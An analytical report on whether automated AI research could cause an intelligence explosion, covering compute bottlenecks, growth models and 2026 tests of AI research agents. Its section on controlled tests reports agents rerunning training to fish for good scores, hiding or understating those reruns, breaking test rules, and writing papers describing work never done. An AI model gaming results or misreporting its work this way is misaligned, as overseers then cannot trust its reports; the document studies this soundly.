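Greenblatt and Lifland answer arguments like this by imagining aliens who have similar computers but think 50 times more slowly than we do. The aliens might also suppose that faster thinking wouldn't help them much, and they would be wrong. Unless we have evidence that we are near a limit, we have no more reason than they do to expect little gain from thinking faster.

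But the aliens could find such evidence by recording how they spend their time. In the example above, they would spend 98% of a project thinking, while human researchers would spend 50%. Similar records could show how much AI companies would gain. In practice, researchers do other work while an experiment runs, so the example exaggerates how much waiting slows them down. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that anyone could be confident about the size of the gain without experiments that vary the amount of labour.

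Another reply is that companies have adapted to their present mix of people and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp, and its staff would struggle to use them all. If AI research had always had so few people and so many chips, researchers would have found ways to automate more of their experiments, and SlowCorp would do much better than a company that lost most of its staff overnight. The drop in progress from NormalCorp to SlowCorp is therefore a poor guide to the gain from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, though AutomatedCorp's fast AI staff would have plenty of time to adapt.

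A related worry is that extra labour is useless without more computing. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that computing for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between AlexNet and 2025 without becoming useless for lack of people. Critics object that the relevant measure may instead be the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, which has grown much less because the models have grown too.

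The size of an experiment matters for some discoveries. A researcher interviewed by Forethought said that training from human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Researchers who had only the smaller models could have rejected a very useful method. Carefully choosing the smallest informative scale would reduce this problem but not remove it.

AutomatedCorp might also aim for a smaller final model, so that it could run many experiments close to the final size. If it used a thousand times less computing power for the final run, it would need a little over six years of algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's rate of threefold per year to make up the difference. At 20 times that pace, this would take about four months. The plan works only if progress at the smaller scale is that fast and the abilities the smaller model lacks don't depend on size itself.

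The thought experiment contains no data, and its figures of 10 and 20 are guesses. It is still useful because, to answer it, people who expect little acceleration need to give a reason specific to today's AI research. Waiting for large experiments could be one. How far labour can replace computing is a separate question that economists have tried to model.

### Dividing the work among many copies

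Having 200,000 AI researchers helps only if they have different things to do. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one. Standard growth models allow for some duplication, but they also assume that enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress. Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to try changes and learn from the results.

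AI research has the same problem, because no company could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. If each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would still be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many even to store. Researchers therefore have to learn from one group of experiments before choosing the next. They also have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work.

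Trammell calls the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once "parallelization technology". If N is the amount of research effort available and P the amount that these methods can handle, the useful amount is

E = min(N, P)

Suppose a company starts with 10,000 AI researchers and can coordinate all of them. A year later it has a million but can coordinate only 100,000. The other 900,000 add nothing, so its useful workforce has grown tenfold, not a hundredfold.

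The outcome depends on how fast P grows. If P keeps up with the number of researchers, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If P grows more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If P grows more slowly still, full automation might raise the rate of progress only once.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and exchange complete records of their work. But their similarity is also a weakness. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may learn to make their systems more varied. The systems can also become smarter, which would help even if adding more of them did not.

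Nobody has measured these limits well. Trammell proposes giving teams of different sizes the same task and the same amount of time, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what team size extra agents start repeating work, and whether organising the agents better raises that size.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, is more confident that the limits will hold. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but expects each round to lose some of the possible gain, so that progress looks more like a straight line than an accelerating curve. In his example, a researcher benefits greatly from three or four AI agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day.

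An AI manager might find those tasks more easily, so the example is stronger evidence about human supervision than about research. Lambert's argument about complexity applies to AI managers too. Agents do well when they have one number to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts text. But a leading model has to be good at many things, and a change that improves one can damage another. In Lambert's experience, more than 90% of the difficulty in further training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance.

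Lambert also remembers the great excitement between 2017 and 2022 about AutoML, a method of searching automatically for better model designs. It never changed Lambert's own job. But its failure is weak evidence about current AI systems, because they can write new code and propose their own experiments, while AutoML searched through options that people had laid out in advance.

Organisations also add some delay. People decide which projects get computing power, and they are unlikely to give an AI system billions of dollars' worth without supervision. Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly. The delay could matter more if AI did the rest of the work much faster, since each large experiment might still have to wait for a committee to approve it.

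### What AI researchers say limits them

Interviews with AI researchers support the idea that computing is a major limit, though they don't show how large it is. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were at universities and five worked elsewhere. Computing came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

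These counts show how many researchers mentioned each limit. The interviews also covered risks and regulation, so a researcher who didn't mention computing may still have thought it important. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and a single author sorted the answers into categories. People at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while those at universities more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers know more about the latest systems but also have more reason to believe in them.

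Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce a long list. If they are right, finding good ideas also takes computing power, because a developer that can't judge ideas in advance has to test them.

In March 2024, Forethought's five interviewees imagined that each employee at their company had been replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much mental work. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main limit. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster.

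The interviewees disagreed most about how much could be gained by planning experiments better. One said that good researchers already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much anyone can learn from them. Others thought that AI could gain a lot by reading all the existing research, or by picking more of the few experiments that produce most of the value. The interviews can't settle this because they covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks. None of the five had seen AI do the work it does now.

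Toner and colleagues describe a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, universities, government and other organisations. The participants disagreed partly because they pictured automation differently. Some expected each task AI took over to speed up the automation of the next, so progress would accelerate or, if the gains were too small, level off. Others expected a few hard tasks to limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. A third possibility was that progress might be rapid, but people would keep finding new and necessary work that AI couldn't yet do.

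Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not end the disagreement. If AI fails at a task, one side sees a lasting limit and the other a problem that better tools will soon fix. If AI succeeds, sceptics can say the task was unusually easy to define and check. The workshop's report, which Greenblatt co-wrote, suggests tracking how companies divide their spending between staff, AI agents and computing. It also suggests comparing how much computing they give to experiments planned by AI with how much they give to those planned by people, which would show how far they trust AI's judgement.

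### How short could a cycle become?

Suppose one cycle of AI improvement takes ten months, with three for thinking and coding, three for running experiments, three for the main training run, and one for further training and checks. Doing the thinking and coding 50 times faster cuts that part to about two days, but the cycle still takes just over seven months. To finish the cycle 20 times faster, a company would also have to cut the other seven months of work to about 13 days.

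The company could get part of the speed-up from making more improvement in each cycle. If each cycle took two and a half months and brought five times as much improvement, progress would also be 20 times faster. Better experiments could increase the improvement per cycle, while smaller models and more efficient training could shorten the cycle. Chan and colleagues add that a developer can keep improving the same model through further training instead of starting again, though they don't know how far this can go. They found no direct evidence of how much slow steps such as training runs would limit progress.

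Some delays would be hard to remove. A discovery that works only in large models needs at least one large experiment, and a company that has run out of chips has to wait for somebody to make more. Safety checks also take time, but a developer can shorten them by accepting less evidence. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 but gave no formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long, and Anthropic released the model without one.

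## Economic models of whether successive cycles get shorter

Better AI systems can do more research, which should shorten the next cycle. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which should lengthen it. Most forecasts of accelerating AI progress start from a standard equation in growth economics that weighs these two effects against each other.

### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI algorithms, measured by how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If A doubles, the same result takes half the computing. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology, which Ord writes as

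dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers and a β of 0.5, the percentage growth rate of A halves each time A quadruples.

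Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing, C. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

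With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, the factor is 0.93. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, the total for all later doublings as well is

1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + … = 1 / (1 − 2^(−0.1)) ≈ 15

A would therefore reach infinity in about 15 times the length of the first doubling, or seven and a half years if the first doubling took six months. With λ at 0.4, the factor is 1.07, so each doubling takes longer than the last, and the eleventh takes about twice as long as the first. Automating the research still speeds it up at first, but the gain fades.

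Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. An explosion in the equation means only that progress might follow this path for a while, until something the equation leaves out slows it down.

### What a fixed testing delay changes

The equation leaves out the length of a cycle. It treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped to produce the next. Suppose instead that every doubling also needs a one-month test that no amount of AI labour can shorten. A hundred doublings then take at least a hundred months, however fast the research becomes, and infinitely many would take forever, so the explosion after seven and a half years can't happen.

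The one-month test might make little difference for a long time, though. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months of research, the research takes longer than the test for the first 26 doublings. By then algorithms would be 67 million times as efficient, which may be more than is possible. If progress continued, A would approach one doubling a month, or about a 4,000-fold increase each year. A three-month delay, about as long as a main training run, would matter sooner. It would equal the research time after ten doublings and eventually limit growth to 16-fold a year.

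These figures assume one doubling per cycle. If later cycles brought larger gains, A could double in less time than a single test takes, but it would still never become infinite by a fixed date. Ord proved that this can happen only if the cycle times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Cycles of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on would meet this condition, since they add up to one year. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on would not, because their total grows without limit even though the cycles shrink towards zero.

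Ord expects growth to speed up as machines replace people, settle at a fast exponential rate once cycles can't get any shorter, and level off as AI nears some limit. That path could still be dangerous, because a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year even without an explosion in the mathematical sense.

### Estimating the exponents from history

The history of human research gives an estimate of λ/β, which economists call the return to research. If algorithms and research effort both grow at steady rates, L^λ × A^(−β) has to stay constant. This means that λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of algorithms, so

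λ/β = growth rate of algorithms / growth rate of research effort

As Trammell explains, the conventional model therefore predicts an explosion after full automation if algorithms have been improving faster than research effort has grown.

Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. Two of the three have 90% intervals that extend below 1, so they are also compatible with a slowdown. Averaging the estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, so what takes a year at today's rate would take five weeks. Progress would become infinite about two months later, so the equation would have to stop being realistic before then.

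An average λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Economists normally set λ at 1 or less to allow for duplicated work. The ratio of the two exponents determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between them. If both were half as large, the return to research would be the same, but reaching ten times the pace would take 32 months instead of 17.

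Chan and colleagues give further reasons for caution. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers in each area, which misses useful work in neighbouring areas. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from larger computers. On the other hand, the estimates mostly leave out later training and better tools. They also don't account for the possibility that a smarter system makes discoveries that no number of weaker ones would make.

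### Can labour replace computing?

The simple equation includes AI researchers but not experiments. Companies need compute to test ideas, and how much a shortage of compute limits them depends on how well extra thinking can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits how fast research can go.

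Suppose labour and computing start at equal levels and have equal weight in research, and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing stays the same. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 2, total research effort grows 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, research effort slightly less than doubles, and even unlimited labour could not more than double it.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by using far more computing per employee, that suggests the two can replace each other. Each 1% rise in the relative cost of labour went with a rise of about 2.6% in research computing per employee. This gives an estimate for σ of 2.58, which would imply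 that a shortage of computing would not stop an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Each calculation became cheaper over the decade, but the models grew so much that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. An explosion would then require new ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They think this is implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

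The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The figures for research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu applied one ratio to every company and year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio.

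The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the version with large experiments. If research computing is always a third of training computing, the number of near-full-size experiments a company can run never changes, yet that number is one of the two inputs whose effects the regression is supposed to compare. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

The more optimistic result is also less robust than it looks. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes.

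Better data on spending would help resolve the dispute, but the dispute is also about what AI researchers could learn from small experiments. People can already use very small models to predict some results for large ones. If AI gets better at this, the same stock of chips will support more useful experiments, and the past behaviour of companies staffed by people will be a poor guide.

### A chain of elasticities

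*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues published in September 2026, avoids having to specify how labour and computing combine. It asks how strongly each part of the AI improvement cycle responds to the part before it. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, and the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it. AI progress accelerates without growing outside inputs if

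(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The earlier model of full automation is a special case in which doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles research effort. The last two terms then multiply to 1, so only the return to research matters.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while staff and chips have also roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training computing, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if one extra point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores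 one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

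The comparison combines one model's score with another model's productivity gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also covers only the work people do, and research needs computing too. If researchers account for a third of research costs, as one estimate of training costs suggests, a fourfold gain in their work raises total research effort by only about 60%. The loop would then have about a fifth of the necessary strength.

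The estimate could also make the loop look weaker than it is, because an average of 9% may hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought all of it, the recent gain would be 19% a point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

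The result is also sensitive to how fast algorithms have improved. Published estimates for leading models run from 2.5 times a year, for pretraining alone, to ten times a year for all methods together. Let a be the yearly improvement in algorithms and u the productivity gain over 16 points. Keeping the other values the same, the strength of the loop is

(ln a / ln 3) × 6.5 × (ln u / 16)

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Strength if u = 1.4 | Strength if u = 2 | Strength if u = 4 |
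|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The gains of 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey in early 2026. Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1, but all of these figures come from published estimates. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the loop was below the threshold than of how far below it was.

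### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

A loop above the threshold might improve only some of AI's capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. So even above the threshold, AI could keep improving at tests without becoming much more capable elsewhere, as Reed worries, unless it found the better learning method that Forethought expects.

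The loop could also start and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient would cut the total computing to 50.5% of the original amount, so by Amdahl's law training as a whole becomes less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary burst a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most at first where results are easy to check, such as in running existing models more efficiently.

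*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a similar limit on labour. In the model, research consists of many tasks that all have to be done, and AI can do only some of them. Cheaper AI increases the work done on those tasks, while more capable AI leaves fewer tasks for people. When tasks depend on one another, running more copies of the AI soon brings little benefit unless the human share also keeps shrinking. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so it can't show whether computing would become the next limit.

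Some algorithms may also need large models to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is training computing. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. There is evidence that past improvements in algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. That may be because companies expected to have more computing each year and looked for methods that would use it. If their computing were fixed, they would have reason to look for different methods.

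### When AI pays for more chips

Most of these models hold computing power constant, but a company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop and allows progress in one area of research to help others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere produced a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. Tasks that remained hard to automate didn't prevent it as long as automation advanced quickly enough.

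The result shows that software doesn't have to sustain the loop alone. The six-year figure is much less reliable, because a chip factory takes years to build and only a few generations of factories could be built in six years. The argument about fixed delays therefore applies more strongly to hardware than to software. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

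### Simulating the speed and size of an explosion

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from historical data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulated what might happen if it did. The simulation starts once a company has the AI workforce that Forethought's interviewees imagined, which does 900 times the mental work of its human researchers. In the simulation, computing power for experiments stays fixed, and nobody pauses the work to understand it or check its safety.

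Each simulation draws three uncertain values at random:

- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The return to research, adjusted for fixed computing, is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates if it is above 1, which happens in about 60% of cases.
- Software can improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten before it reaches its limits. The return falls with each doubling and is zero at the limit.

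Forethought treats labour and computing as partial substitutes, with σ equal to 1. Labour then affects research only through an exponent α below 1, which makes acceleration harder. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last, so in the earlier example, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, doublings would get shorter only if α were above 0.83.

The study attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress is equivalent to six years of progress from software alone. The table compares the study's results with what the same range of initial speed-ups would produce if progress did not later accelerate, slow down or reach a limit.

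| Overall progress, at the recent pace | With feedback (Forethought) | Initial speed-up only |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth within a year | About 60% | 60% |
| At least 10 years' worth within a year | About 20% | 17% |
| At least 3 years' worth within four months | About 40% | 21% |
| At least 10 years' worth within four months | About 10% | 0% |

Over a full year, feedback hardly changes the odds. Simulations in which progress accelerates seem to roughly balance those in which it slows down or reaches a limit. The one-year forecasts therefore depend mainly on the initial speed-up, which Forethought estimated partly from thought experiments and surveys of researchers. Feedback matters more for short bursts, and nearly doubles the chance of three years' progress within four months.

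Three years of AI progress is substantial, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's o3. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year isn't achievable without a new paradigm, but it calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

### Is the loop far too weak?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, in a September 2026 guest post on economist Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and to become superhuman in areas where computers can check the answers. But he doubts that even fully automated research would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

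Part of his case is that AI does worse in real research than on tests. According to figures from OpenAI, its models completed without help only 86% of internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and 80% of those that would take about 15 minutes. On METR's programming tests, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on tasks that take people three hours. Fully automated research would require AI to complete long series of such tasks, so frequent small failures would add up.

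OpenAI's results for July were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year, which weakens the case that the gap was closing quickly. But some progress may not show up in the average if researchers set harder tasks as the models improved. The figures also measure work done without help, and a self-improvement loop can become stronger while people still correct mistakes. A model that fails one short task in seven may save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are easy to spot.

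Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate suggests that the feedback loop would need to be a little under twice as strong for successive cycles to get shorter, a much smaller gap than Naam's. Much of the difference could come from how AI's help is counted. With a productivity gain of 1.4 instead of 4, their method also gives a loop about seven times too weak. Counting human work as only a third of research gives a loop about five times too weak. Naam's range is therefore plausible on cautious assumptions, but the available data don't establish it.

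Chan and colleagues are closer to the opposite view. They accept that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues' work for this, so it isn't independent support. Smith, who published Naam's post, is undecided, and doubts that the answer matters much in practice because AI is already improving so quickly.

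### Which inputs are measured

The models share several inputs, and the best-measured ones tend not to be the ones that matter most to the dispute.

| Input | Evidence | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained from more training computing | 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold increase | Best measured, though better algorithms may not have the same effect |
| Growth of research staff and chips | Staff up 2 to 3 times a year, and the world's AI chips 3.3 times | Estimated from outside the companies |
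| Improvement in algorithms | 2.5 to 10 times a year for leading models | Rough, with little data on models since 2024 |
| Research effort gained from more capable AI | Mostly what staff say about their own productivity | Poorly known |
| Computing spent on running AI researchers | No company publishes its share of research costs | Unknown |
| Substitution between labour and computing | Estimates of 2.58 and about zero | Contradictory |
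| Limits of software | 6 to 16 powers of ten | Largely guesswork |
| Shortest possible cycle | No measurement | Zero by assumption in continuous models |

AI companies could fill several of these gaps. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compares their progress. Using AI agents in place of people would make this cheaper. Companies could also ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both, which would be cheaper still. If doubling the researchers helped much less than doubling both, that would suggest a shortage of computing.

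Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long their cycles take, especially the main training run and later training. Good figures for a few years could show whether cycles were getting shorter and which step was taking up a growing share of each cycle. They couldn't prove that an explosion was coming, because that depends on how far cycles can eventually shrink.

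## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Economic models of AI progress depend on how much research an AI system can do. Several groups tested this in 2026 by giving AI systems a research problem and measuring the result. Some of the tests also show what a system does when its idea is wrong. An AI agent has no career to protect, so Planck's principle should not apply to it. If human stubbornness causes most of the delay in science, an agent with enough time and computing power should give up a bad approach soon after the evidence shows that it doesn't work.

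### Six days with an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

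The team took research questions from two papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference. The first was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, computing time for experiments and full web access.

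The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1. They criticised the choice of data and found the writing very hard to follow. The agent working on the alarm had tried a few warning signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work, which the paper's grader called a huge leap. The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

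The agents gave up their best ideas too soon and then held on to weaker ones. The agent studying personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly based on small tests, and spent the remaining days on a paper about why they failed. Neither agent fundamentally changed direction after that.

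The agents sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which accepted none of them in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. David Africa, one of the graders, observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agents could have handed the question to a fresh copy that knew nothing of the failed work, much as Grove imagined a successor taking over at Intel, but they rarely did.

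The agents also had money left, having spent only $1,130 and $1,235, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. The agents got through the early parts of the revision cycle quickly, but they could not come up with a better idea when the evidence went against them. That inability, rather than slow thinking or waiting for results, therefore caused the delay.

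But the study tested only two questions, and an agent that wrote an acceptable paper two times out of three would fail both tests one time in nine. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result. No human team tried to answer the same questions in six days. Kapoor and Narayanan, who forecast slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, belong to the study's core team. The team acknowledges that its views could have influenced the study, and it published the reviews so that others could check its conclusions.

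The team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, and saw most of the same failures. This agent did spend its whole budget, in just over two days. It had little left when it began testing its solution on a larger scale, so more money might have helped it.

Newer models have done somewhat better on open questions in other sciences. The magazine Inc. Russia describes a test in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 unsolved problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all the requirements, and 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because they described work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 papers that passed this check, while six of the nine systems wrote none. Astra was also the judge, which may have helped its score. It typically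 needed just over an hour per problem, while some systems took more than ten times as long and did worse. Extra time alone therefore did not fix a poor approach.

### Matching a recent discovery

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent something as useful as a recent human discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new method for the later stages of training. The standard to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the paper that introduced SDPO or had access to the internet.

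Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time and excluded gains that came from breaking the rules of the test, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. This result may understate what Anthropic's models can do, because the company deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, according to Kirgis and colleagues.

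Both systems made their results look better than they were. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left out its reruns entirely. A company that relied on such reports might keep a useless method, but checking every result takes up some of the time that AI saves.

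Carrying out the idea was also difficult. Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method but still did not match the original. Fable 5.1 started to build it and gave up after several bad results, although this time the approach was right. An agent therefore has to judge whether a bad result means the idea or the experiment is wrong, rather than simply learn to change direction sooner.

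SDPO is also a demanding standard, because Epoch AI chose it after it had worked. Many human researchers were presumably trying to improve training at the same time and found nothing as good. A typical research team with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have failed to match it.

### Tests with quick scores

AI did much better in *TasteVal*, which measures how well a researcher designs experiments and learns from the results. It has eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful prompts. The AI being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent carries it out on a single chip. The coding agent is the same in every run. Each run can last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computing.

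Jaffe and Sherburn, who designed the test, recruited 24 human experts to work on the same problems with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's score is the amount of computing the expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the amount the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the model scores 2.

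Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so it would take about 17 hours to reach a result that took the best expert 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight problems and scores differed greatly between them. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' scores, which measure how fast they reach a given result, have doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

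The transcripts also show some weaknesses in how Fable 5.1 revised its ideas. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also seldom abandoned an idea partway through, and it combined several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

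Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents even more structured work. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce one kind of bad behaviour, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, in a small model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate program. It then began a new session with notes on its earlier attempts and a ranking of every agent's methods, and could repeat this cycle for up to 48 hours.

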